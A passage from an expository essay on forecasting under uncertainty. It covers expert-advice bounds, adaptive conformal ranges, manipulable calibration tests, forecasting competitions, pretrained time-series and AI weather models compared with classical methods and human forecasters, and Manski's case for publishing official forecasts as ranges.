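The bound has a more serious weakness when the best expert changes over time. Suppose expert A is perfect for the first 500 rounds and wrong in all the rest, expert B is the reverse, and the other eight do worse overall. A and B each have a total loss of 500, so the bound allows the forecaster a loss of 534, even though switching from A to B after round 500 would have produced no loss. She can instead treat each schedule that switches experts at most once as an expert. There are 89,920 such schedules, and one of them has no loss, so the bound limits her loss to 76. But if the best expert changes every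 few rounds, these schedules do not help much either. The bound holds for any future, but it guarantees a small loss only if some expert or schedule on the list does well.

A forecaster who must answer yes or no can be wrong every day if an adversary can predict her answers. Yet if one expert always says "rain" and another always says "dry", one of them is right at least half the time. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, therefore let the forecaster choose at random and count her expected mistakes. The adversary may know her probabilities, but not the result of each draw.

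### Ranges that correct themselves

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapt conformal prediction to changing conditions by adjusting one number. Suppose the target is to miss 10 percent of outcomes, so α = 0.1. The forecaster builds each range from past errors as usual, but uses a working level α*ₜ* in place of α. After each outcome she updates it:

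α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

Here errₜ is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level stays steady when there are nine hits for every miss, which is the target.

For the guarantee to hold, the forecaster has to give an infinite range whenever the level falls below 0 and an empty one whenever it rises above 1. An infinite range cannot miss and an empty one cannot hit, so the level can never go below −γ or above 1 + γ. It is also equal to its starting value plus γ times the sum of all the differences α − err*ₜ*. If the level stays within limits, that sum must too, so the average difference shrinks as rounds accumulate. After *T* rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

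(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(*T*γ)

With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the maximum gap between the actual and target miss rates is 0.091 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0091 after 10,000. After 1,000 rounds, a "90 percent" range could therefore have contained as few as 81 percent of outcomes.

| Step size | Largest coverage error after 1,000 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | Misses in a row before an infinite range, from a level of 0.1 |
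|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 1.8 points | 23 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 points | 0.9 points | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 point | 0.1 points | 2 |

A larger step gives a better bound but less stable ranges. With a step of 0.1, two misses in a row push the level to −0.08, and the next eight ranges are infinite. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because the level then moved fairly smoothly but could still react to change.

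Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices, measured by the squared daily return, using a standard forecasting model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. Over windows of 500 days, the adaptive ranges' coverage stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would have if misses were independent. Ranges with a fixed level missed badly for some companies, including the mortgage lender Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They present results for four of the 12 shares, chosen because the fixed level clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

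The guarantee is much weaker than these results. Nine infinite ranges followed by an empty one, repeated forever, would have exactly 90 percent coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) attributes the long-run result entirely to how the level is updated, which depends only on the record of hits and misses.

In practice, the clinic could reach its 90 percent target without ever giving a useful range. If its prediction error grew by a day with each patient, every finite range based on past errors would miss. The level would soon fall below zero, and from then on the clinic would give nine infinite ranges for each finite one that missed. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if nobody clips the level to keep it within bounds, so a clinic that refused to publish infinite ranges would lose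 the guarantee.

Long-run coverage also allows misses to cluster. Starting from a level of 0.1 with a step of 0.01, the method can miss every outcome in a 12-day crisis, and more if a calm period has raised the level. Gibbs and Candès's first result for shorter periods assumed that the size of the shifts was known, the data followed a hidden Markov model, and nobody refitted the forecasting model. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), removes these assumptions. It limits how far the working level can stray, on average over a short period, from the level that would have given the right coverage. Turning this into a statement about coverage requires assuming that coverage changes smoothly with the level.

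### Passing a calibration test while knowing nothing

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 40 percent of the days when she forecasts a 40 percent chance of rain, and similarly for every other forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days if she randomises her forecasts, so calibration alone does not show that she knows anything about the weather.

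A forecaster who does not randomise can fail to be calibrated. An adversary could make it rain whenever her forecast is below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise. It would then rain on every day with a forecast of 40 percent and on no day with a forecast of 70 percent.

A later method of Foster's shows why randomising helps. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain only as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent, and records how often it rained after each forecast. Forecasts of 0 can never have been too high, and forecasts of 100 can never have been too low, so there must be either a forecast that has been exactly right, which she uses again, or two neighbouring forecasts, the lower of which has been too low and the higher too high.

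Suppose it rained on 50 of the 100 days when a forecaster said 40 percent, and on 40 of the 100 days when she said 50 percent. The first forecast was too low by 10 days and the second too high by 10 days, so she tosses a coin to choose between 40 and 50 percent.

| Her forecast | Change in its error if it rains | Change in its error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | +0.6 days | −0.4 days |
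| 50 percent | −0.5 days | +0.5 days |
| Average over the coin toss | +0.05 days | +0.05 days |

The adversary does equally badly with rain and with dry weather. The remaining 0.05 is half the gap between the two forecasts, so the forecaster can make it as small as she likes by using a list of more closely spaced forecasts. If the two errors were unequal, she would choose the forecast with the smaller error more often.

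The guarantee requires the adversary to choose the outcome before the coin lands. This is reasonable for rain, but not for a bank run that a published forecast might help to cause. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) replaces the coin with a little imprecision, by letting the forecaster announce two neighbouring values, such as 40 and 50 percent, and judging her by the better one.

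Calibration by itself implies little skill. If rainy and dry days alternate forever, someone who always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could forecast without error. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that a calibrated forecaster's average squared error is, in the long run, about as low as that of the best constant forecast, which is 0.25 in the alternating example.

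### Can a better test expose an ignorant forecaster?

An inspector could check calibration only on chosen days, such as Mondays or days that follow a dry day. The forecaster who always says 50 percent would fail the second check on the alternating sequence, because it always rains after a dry day. But Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved that a forecaster who knows the list of checks can pass all of them on any sequence. The list can be infinite, as long as the checks can be numbered one by one.

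The manipulation Lehrer describes is also a form of learning. To pass the check for days after a dry day, the forecaster must eventually put the chance of rain on those days close to 100 percent. Her forecasts are then good, although she still knows nothing about why it rains. The more patterns the checks cover, the less her initial ignorance matters to someone using the forecasts.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extend the result well beyond calibration. Their result covers any test that uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts actually made, and that someone who knew the true process would pass with a probability of, say, 95 percent. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the process can also pass it with a probability as close to 95 percent as she likes, whatever the outcomes.

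She can pass one simple test without randomising. The inspector compares her average forecast with the share of rainy days. She forecasts 100 percent whenever her past forecasts have been too low on average, 0 when they have been too high, and 50 when they have been exactly right. The total of her forecasts then never differs from the number of rainy days by more than half a day, so after 1,000 days the two averages are within 0.05 percentage points of each other.

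The general proof treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature chose the weather at random and the forecaster knew the probabilities, she could announce them and pass, since the test rarely rejects the truth. The minimax theorem implies that, under certain conditions, she can pass almost as often without knowing the probabilities by choosing her theory at random in a suitable way, whatever sequence nature picks.

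Olszewski and Sandroni describe ways to avoid this result. An inspector can demand a complete theory in advance, including what the forecaster would predict after events that never happen. Some tests that use these extra predictions cannot be manipulated, and a true theory still passes them. The inspector can also keep the test secret, which helps because no single strategy protects an ignorant forecaster against every test she might face.

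An ignorant forecaster can sometimes pass a test even when she must supply a complete theory. Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, describes an inspector who compares a forecaster with a benchmark over a fixed number of days. The forecaster passes if her theory gave the weather that occurred a higher probability than the benchmark did. Suppose the test lasts ten days and the benchmark gives the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of rainy and dry days. An ignorant forecaster can pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible, and divide its probability among the others. She passes unless that sequence occurs, so her chance of passing is 1,023 in 1,024. Pomatto cites a more general result by Olszewski and Sandroni: an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that must reach a verdict in finite time and is unlikely to reject a true theory, whichever theory is true.

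Pomatto's solution is to assume something about the process. If everyone accepts that each day's rain is independent and has the same unknown probability, an ignorant forecaster has to name one probability. If she says 30 percent and the truth is 60, a long record will show that she is wrong. She could hedge by mixing several probabilities, but the mixture is not a permitted theory, so the inspector can reject it at once. When every process is allowed, any mixture is a permitted theory, and she can use one to avoid rejection. Pomatto proves that such a test exists exactly when some mixture of the permitted theories is far enough from each of them.

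Manski's trade-off therefore applies to a forecaster's record too. Without an assumption about the data-generating process, a good record does not show that the forecaster understands it.

A user who only wants good forecasts may not need to know whether the forecaster understands anything. Comparing the forecaster's losses with those of rivals and simple rules on the same days is more informative for that purpose. If an event happens every other day, a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes the calibration test but has a much larger loss than a rival who noticed the pattern.

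### When two successful forecasters must agree

Two calibrated forecasters can disagree forever, as the alternating example shows, but under a stricter standard they cannot. The statistician Philip Dawid called this kind of result "Jeffreys's law" in 1984, after the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys's remark that a law which keeps fitting the data becomes a reliable basis for inference "whether the law is true or not".

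Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, tests forecasters by betting. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster, who must accept bets at the odds her forecasts imply. If her probabilities are right, the chance that the sceptic's money ever grows 50-fold is at most 1 in 50, so a large gain is evidence against her forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster always says 60 percent and the other 40 percent. The sceptic can place bets with these results:

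| Outcome | Money against the 60 percent forecaster | Money against the 40 percent forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | × 0.83 | × 1.25 |
| Dry | × 1.25 | × 0.83 |

The product of the two sums grows by about 4 percent a day, whatever the weather. After 200 days it is about 3,500, so the sceptic must have multiplied the money bet against at least one forecaster by 59 or more. The sceptic can do this without knowing which forecaster is wrong, as long as their forecasts differ. For both forecasters to keep the sceptic from making large gains, their forecasts for the next day have to become nearly the same.

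This is consistent with the results on manipulation. An ignorant forecaster can prepare for a test she knows, but here the bets against her depend on a rival's forecasts. She cannot prepare without seeing those forecasts, and if she does see them, the simplest way to survive is to copy them.

Vovk proves a similar result for forecasts of the entire future. Either the two forecasters' probabilities converge, or the sceptic's money from betting against at least one of them grows without limit. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved an earlier version in 1962, but it required the two forecasters to agree to some extent about which events were possible. *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) also allows the betting test to include forecasters who learn from more than the recorded outcomes, such as a weather service that receives data from stations around the world.

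A 200-day record can settle a dispute about tomorrow's rain, but the law sets no time by which forecasters must agree about long-range outcomes, such as the climate in 2100. The law also requires that the outcomes eventually become known. In Vovk's example, two forecasters hold fixed and very different views and no outcome is ever revealed, so the sceptic never wins anything from either. The researchers who disagree about the silent households in the bus survey are in the same position.

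### Knowing part of the process

The guarantees so far apply to any sequence, while a conventional model assumes one process or one family of processes. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) studies assumptions between these two. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over the whole sequence of outcomes, and any member may be the true distribution. Convex means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. For example, "the probability of a flood is between 20 and 60 percent each spring" is an incomplete model.

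Kosoy's main example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every second value repeats the one before, such as 11 00 00 11 00. The first value in each pair can be anything, and an adversary may choose it after seeing the forecasts. A forecaster who tries to model the whole sequence will fail, but one who notices the repetition can predict every second value perfectly.

Kosoy proves that a forecaster can start with a finite or infinite list of incomplete models, without knowing which are true, and the forecasts will almost certainly converge to every model on the list that the truth satisfies. In the example, the forecaster's probability that the second value of a pair will match the first approaches 100 percent, both for the next pair and for pairs well into the future. Expert-advice methods usually offer guarantees only for the short term.

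The proof sets up an imaginary betting market in which the forecasts are the prices. Each incomplete model has its own gamblers, who bet only when the prices conflict with it. If the first value is 1 and the market gives a 50 percent chance that the second will be 1, a gambler for the repetition model bets on 1 and wins every time. Kosoy shows that one can always set prices so that the gamblers as a whole make no profit. Each gambler can then win only a limited amount, so the prices cannot keep conflicting with a model that is true.

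The theorem shows that suitable prices exist, but not how to calculate them efficiently or how many observations the forecaster will need. It also helps only if the list contains a description that stays true of the data. If the pairs stopped repeating after 10,000 values, the repetition model would be false and the theorem would give no guarantee for it. The future may differ from the past in any way the incomplete model allows, but the forecaster still relies on one feature staying the same.

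How much she learns also depends on how specific that feature is. If the only true model on her list is the one for floods, her forecasts will approach the range of 20 to 60 percent, but they may settle anywhere in it or keep moving. The town would still need a decision rule such as minimax regret to decide whether to put up flood barriers.

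## Do methods that assume less forecast more accurately?

Manski's law is about credibility, and a forecast can be accurate even if nobody had good reason to believe it. Researchers have to compare forecasts with outcomes to find out which methods are accurate.

### How a false assumption can help

Suppose a quantity varies around an unknown mean with a variance of 1, and a forecaster has five independent observations. If she estimates the mean by their average, she assumes nothing about where the mean is, and her expected squared error is 1/5, or 0.20. If she ignores the data and assumes that the mean is zero, her squared error is the square of the true mean. When the true mean is 0.3, this error is only 0.09, although her assumption is false. Predicting the next outcome adds the variance of 1 to both errors, which makes them 1.20 and 1.09.

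Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. The average is unbiased but changes a lot from one sample of five to the next, while zero is always wrong by the same small amount. The advantage of assuming zero disappears with more data. With 12 observations, the average has an expected squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.09 for assuming zero.

The forecaster could also assume only that the mean is between −0.5 and 0.5, and shrink the average toward zero by multiplying it by some number *w*. If the true mean is μ, her expected squared error is *w*²/5 + (1 − *w*)²μ². Choosing *w* = 5/9 minimizes the largest expected squared error over that range.

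| Estimate of the mean | Error if the true mean is 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five observations | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5/9 of the average | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

If the true mean is 0.3, the forecaster does worst with the plain average, which assumes nothing about the mean, and best with the weak assumption, which is true. If the true mean is 1, both assumptions are false and the plain average is best, but the weak assumption increases the error far less than assuming zero does. An assumption can help even if she doesn't believe it, but she needs some reason to think it is not far wrong.

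A doubtful assumption can also make a range more accurate. The interval score, a common measure, adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing the outcome, and lower scores are better. For 95 percent ranges, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. In the large version of the bus survey, the Bayesian who assumed that silent households were like the others had a range of 59 to 61 percent, which scores 2 if it contains the true share. The worst-case range of 30 to 80 percent always scores 50, which is better only if the Bayesian's range misses the true share by more than 1.2 points. The analyst's range of 55 to 65 percent scores 10 if it contains the true share, and it scores better than the Bayesian's range if the Bayesian's misses by more than 0.2 points.

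Forecasting competitions score single numbers or ranges with stated probabilities. They therefore provide little evidence about ranges like Manski's, which usually come without probabilities.

### From simple methods to machine learning

The best-known forecasting contests are the M competitions, which the researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. Competitors forecast many time series, and the organizers score the forecasts against later values that were hidden from the competitors. In the first three competitions, sophisticated methods generally did not beat simple ones, according to *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022). In the first competition, the most accurate method by percentage error was simple exponential smoothing, applied after removing seasonal patterns. Its forecast is a weighted average of past values, with less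 weight on older ones.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, give two reasons why simple methods can forecast more accurately than complicated ones. Complicated models are more likely to overfit, and simple methods tend to lose less accuracy when the data-generating process changes.

Simple methods can make strong assumptions. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecast for every future period, though few people believe that sales or prices will stay exactly level. Its success supports estimating few parameters from a short series, but it doesn't show that weaker assumptions about the future improve accuracy.

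The fourth competition, M4, ended in 2018 and used 100,000 series. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods (*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022)). None of the six entries that used only machine learning beat the organizers' simple benchmark, the average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. But the winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of nine simpler methods.

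Makridakis and colleagues later ran leading methods from the first, third and fourth competitions on the data from all three. The M4 runner-up did best on every measure for the first and fourth datasets, and on all but one for the third. A simple average of the forecasts from exponential smoothing and ARIMA (models that predict from recent values and recent errors) was almost as good on one of the measures and much easier to compute.

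In the M5 competition, which ended in 2020, entrants forecast unit sales at Walmart. All of the top 50 methods used machine learning (*A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024)). *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) reports that the winning entries were more than 20 percent more accurate than the best benchmark.

The size of this advantage depends on how accuracy is averaged across series. M5 weighted series by past sales and averaged over many levels, from single products to the company's total. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) gives every series equal weight and finds exponential smoothing 0.57 percent more accurate than a machine-learning ensemble.

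Machine learning methods gained from having thousands of related series. A method that learns from all of them at once does not have to work out each product's pattern from its own short record. It makes weaker assumptions about the shape of any one series, but adds the assumption that patterns in some series also appear in others.

### The "Golden Rule" review

In 2015, J. Scott Armstrong, Kesten Green and Andreas Graefe proposed a "Golden Rule of Forecasting", which is to be conservative, meaning that a forecast should agree with what people know about the present and the past. They derived 28 guidelines from the rule, such as damping a trend when there is reason to doubt that it will last. They found 105 papers with experiments that compared forecasts made with and without such a guideline, and concluded that 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors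 by more than 40 percent on average.

The main weakness is that Armstrong, Green and Graefe wrote the guidelines, chose which papers counted as tests, and judged what each paper showed. A success rate of 97 percent is surprisingly high for a field in which M5 reversed one of M4's main results within two years. Independent judges might have agreed with most of the verdicts, but the count of 102 does not show that.

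Even if the review is right, it supports something different from Manski's advice. A forecaster who damps a trend guesses that the trend will fade and can still publish a single number. Manski would have the forecaster report what follows both if it fades and if it does not.

### Pretrained models against classical ones

In recent years, companies and universities have trained neural networks on very large collections of time series and applied them to new series without refitting. On the public benchmark GIFT-Eval, three of these models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026).

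Public benchmarks can overstate the accuracy of pretrained forecasting models because the test data may have been part of their training. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) cites an analysis of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6 percent of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data.

Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing nine data-generating processes and simulating 7,200 series from them, each with 24 to 200 observations. They compared how well TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, and five classical methods forecast the next 12 values. The table shows each method's average error as a multiple of the best method's, across 36 combinations of process and series length.

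| Method | Median multiple | Worst multiple |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Same value as one season ago | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta (winner of the third M competition) | 1.25 | 4.69 |

The last column resembles minimax regret, but uses a ratio instead of a difference. A forecaster who knew nothing about the process could limit her worst case by choosing TimesFM-3. Part of its advantage came from comparing the methods with a seasonal rule that already had the right season length. When Ebrahim and colleagues varied the processes and made the classical methods test for seasonality, the worst multiples were 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for ARIMA.

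The simulation also measured how much a correct assumption improves accuracy. Four of the processes were ARIMA. A version of ARIMA that was given the exact form of the process and only had to estimate its coefficients beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of 16 cases. The automatic version, which had to search for the form, lost most of this advantage on short series. With 24 observations, the search raised its error by 10 to 14 percent on three of the processes.

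Seasonal patterns are even harder to estimate from short records. On two years of monthly data, exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of repeating last year's values, even though an exponential smoothing process had generated the data. The automatic procedure never chose a seasonal model from so few observations. With at least four years of data from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3.

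On real data, the two approaches were closer. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA's average scaled error was 0.54 and TimesFM-3's was 0.61, but the difference was not statistically significant. TimesFM-3 extended some recent movements too far, including the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, it did about as well as the entries that finished fifth to seventh in 2018.

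*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested older pretrained models on live data, such as river flow and air quality, and scored each forecast only once the outcome was known. Most of the eight pretrained models ranked above four classical ones on ten datasets. But TimesFM-2.5, which ranked best for point forecasts, ranked below ARIMA when the score covered the whole predicted distribution.

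The rankings in the live test also differed from those on three fixed benchmarks, where the Chronos-2 model always came first. In the live test, Moirai-2.0 came first on predicted distributions, and Chronos-2 was near the bottom of the pretrained models. Other models, including Chronos-2, then led four weekly rankings. There is good evidence that pretrained models can compete with classical ones, but not that any particular model will stay ahead.

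### Forecasting after a break

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have been studying why economic forecasts fail since the 1990s. They found that a major cause is a shift in the level around which a series moves, and that after such a shift a crude forecast can beat a carefully built model.

Suppose a series moves around a level of 10. In each period it keeps half of its previous distance from that level, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The forecaster knows this process exactly, but then the level jumps to 15 and she does not notice. The table compares her model with two alternatives, leaving out the noise. One repeats the last value. The other adds the model's latest error to its next forecast, which Clements and Hendry call an intercept correction.

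| Periods since the jump | Average outcome | Old model | Same as last period | Old model plus its last miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 14.4 |
| Many | 15.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The old model misses by 2.5 in every period because it keeps pulling the forecast back toward 10. None of the three forecasts predicts the jump, but the other two recover from it.

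Methods that assume less do worse in calm periods. Before the jump, the expected squared error is 1.00 for the model, 1.33 for repeating the last value and 2.00 for the intercept correction. Long after the jump, the old model's error is 7.25, while the errors of the other two methods are the same as before. The extra error from using the old model for one period at the new level is then about the same as the extra error from repeating the last value for 18 calm periods.

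The assumption that the next value will equal the last one is false for this process both before and after the jump. Forecasting with it still works well after the jump if the change lasts, because the errors do not persist. If the series jumped for one period and then returned, repeating the last value would miss both the jump and the return.

Breaks also affect forecast ranges. In one of the processes that Ebrahim and colleagues simulated, the level jumped during the observed record. Every classical method treated the jump as ordinary variability, so its 80 percent ranges contained 97 to 100 percent of the outcomes. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89 percent.

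### Combining models that nobody believes

A forecaster who doubts all of her models can still average their forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are right on average, and their errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The average of the two has an error variance of (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75, which is lower than that of either forecast alone. Averaging ten such forecasts lowers the variance to 0.55, but it stays above 0.5 however many are averaged, because their errors are correlated. Averaging therefore helps most when the models' errors have different causes.

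On the M4 series that Ebrahim and colleagues used, the average of the Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA forecasts was more accurate overall than any of the three. In their simulation, the average was less accurate than ARIMA alone because Theta forecast some seasonal processes very poorly.

The gain from giving better forecasts more weight can be small. If two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 60 and 40 percent, which give a variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. A forecaster has to estimate the best weights from past errors, and with a short record, her estimation mistakes can easily add more variance than the 4 percent the best weights would remove. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) reports that on the much larger M5 dataset, learned weights beat all the competing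 methods at every level of aggregation.

John Geweke and Gianni Amisano extended the idea to probability forecasts in *Optimal Prediction Pools* (2011). A prediction pool is a weighted average of several models' probabilities, using the weights that would have given the best past score. Suppose one model always gives an 80 percent chance of rain, another always gives 20 percent, and it rains on 60 percent of days. A Bayesian who assumes that one of the models is true will soon be almost certain that it is the first. After 100 days with 60 wet ones, the data are about a trillion times as likely under the first model as under the second. A pool gives the first model a weight of two thirds and forecasts 60 percent. Its average log loss is 0.67 a day, compared with 0.78 for the first model alone.

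The Bayesian reasons validly about which model is true, but neither model is. In a study of US share returns, Geweke and Amisano found that the best pool gave positive weight to models that were clearly inferior on their own. A pool can do better than every model in it, whereas the exponential-weights algorithm has a guarantee relative to the best single expert. But the pool's weights come from past performance, so they can be wrong after a structural break.

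Ruben Loaiza-Maya, Gael Martin and David Frazier proposed another approach in *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2021). It starts with beliefs about a set of models, as conventional Bayesian updating does, but raises the weight of the models that forecast best on a measure the user chooses, rather than those that made the observed data most probable. With enough data, and under some technical conditions, the weight concentrates on the model in the set that is most accurate by that measure, even if every model in the set is false.

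Suppose a hospital wants to tell patients the waiting time that only one in 20 will exceed. Waiting times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so the correct answer is 30 days. The forecaster uses a normal distribution, which has the wrong shape, with the same mean. Conventional fitting gives a standard deviation of 10 days and an answer of 26.4 days, which about 7 percent of patients will exceed. Choosing the standard deviation that makes the forecast of this upper limit most accurate raises it to 12.1 days and gives the correct answer.

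But the fitted model becomes worse at everything else. For example, it implies that one patient in 20 will wait less than minus 10 days. Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier found notable gains in accuracy in simulations and on real data, but a forecaster who uses their method has to know which kind of accuracy matters.

Ebrahim and colleagues give an example of a badly chosen error measure. In their simulated series for a product that sells on only about three days in ten, forecasting zero every day had the lowest average absolute error of all the methods, but a shop that used this forecast to order stock would have nothing to sell.

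### Learned forecasters against experts

Some of the most accurate forecasting models now include no explicit description of the process they forecast. Google DeepMind's weather model learns from historical records how storms develop, while conventional models solve equations for the atmosphere. It still depends indirectly on physics, because weather centers produce many of those records by combining observations with a physical model. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Nature* that its three-day cyclone forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

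Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Up to September 6, 2026, the model's storm track errors were smaller than the center's, by as much as 30 percent for forecasts five days ahead. Its track forecasts were also more accurate at most horizons in 2025. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the center's, and both were less accurate than a method that combines leading models and corrects their recent biases.

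Models that learn from past records can still forecast poorly. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were less accurate than the historical average. Human forecasters are also often steadier than AI models. DeepMind had the smallest overall track errors for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, but its predicted track jumped from one forecast to the next, while human forecasters moved theirs gradually. Emergency managers deciding whether to evacuate may reasonably accept slightly larger errors for a steadier forecast.

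The 2026 season was also unusual. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), a very strong El Niño brought a quiet Atlantic and a busy Pacific. Lowry's comparison is still a substantial test because it covers both oceans, but a more typical season could have a different mix of storms.

Forecasters of political and economic events have no physical laws to rely on. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks AI bots and professional forecasters for probabilities on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

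Four of the ten professionals each beat every individual bot, so the best people may still have had an edge. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Combining forecasts works only if most of them are reasonably good. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from another benchmark, comparing AI models with people who have excellent forecasting records.

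### Long horizons and new conditions

These systems get fast feedback. Developers can check a hurricane forecast within days and a Metaculus question within months, then find and correct errors. After the European centre's model failed on intensity, its developers introduced a correction that cut those errors by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 storms. Good Judgment argues in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude from the results. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its point is sound.

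A method that is accurate over a short horizon can be inaccurate over a longer one. Ebrahim and colleagues extended their simulation from 12 steps to 48, and over the last 24 steps ARIMA had a better worst case than TimesFM-3. For one process that had grown and then leveled off near 200, all three pretrained models they tested forecast a decline, with TimesFM-3's average forecast falling to 128. Repeating an earlier value produced about an eighth of TimesFM-3's error.

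Conditions can also change in ways that the training records do not cover. In the live test by Wen and colleagues, all the highlighted models reacted too slowly when the flow of the Potomac River dropped quickly, and they forecast too much water.

Long-term forecasts take a very long time to test. Suppose one forecaster's "90 percent" ranges contain 90 percent of outcomes, and another's contain only 70 percent. In 100 independent tests, the first will be right about 90 times and the second about 70, so a user can tell them apart. If each range covers a ten-year period, 30 years allow only three non-overlapping tests. The worse forecaster has a 34 percent chance of being right in all three, and the better one has a 27 percent chance of missing at least once.

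## Should official forecasts be published as ranges?

Governments often act on forecasts that nobody can check for years, such as the cost of a new law over a decade. They usually publish a single number. Manski argues that many of these numbers imply more certainty than the evidence supports, which he calls "incredible certitude," and that governments should publish ranges instead.

### Six practices behind incredible certitude

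In 2011, Manski sorted the practices he criticizes into six types and gave a main case for each.

| Practice | What goes wrong | Manski's main case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People accept a prediction as true although it may be false | Official cost estimates for US laws |
| Dueling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions | Two studies of cocaine policy |
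| Conflating science and advocacy | Analysts choose assumptions that lead to the conclusion they want | Milton Friedman's argument for school vouchers |
| Wishful extrapolation | Analysts apply findings to new conditions without good grounds | The approval of new drugs |
| Illogical certitude | The conclusion does not follow from the premises | Claims about social policy based on the heritability of IQ |
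| Media overreach | Journalists report research too early or too confidently | A front-page story on the value of kindergarten teachers |

The two cocaine studies, from the mid-1990s, estimated what it would cost to cut US consumption by 1 percent. Analysts at RAND, a research organization, put the extra spending at $34 million for drug treatment and $783 million for controlling production abroad. The Institute for Defense Analyses concluded that disrupting the trade near its source would cost only a few tens of millions a year. The White House drug policy director cited the RAND study in Congress to argue for treatment, and a subcommittee chairman cited the Institute's study to argue for interdiction. Manski chaired a National Research Council committee that found neither study a persuasive basis for policy.

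In 1998, Manski and the criminologist Daniel Nagin studied whether confining young offenders in Utah made them more likely to reoffend. Without assuming anything about how judges choose sentences, they could conclude very little. If judges choose whichever sentence minimizes reoffending, the data suggest that confining everyone would lead to more crime than confining no one. If judges confine only the offenders they consider high-risk, the data suggest the opposite. Readers who disagree about confinement can therefore see that they need to find out how judges choose sentences.

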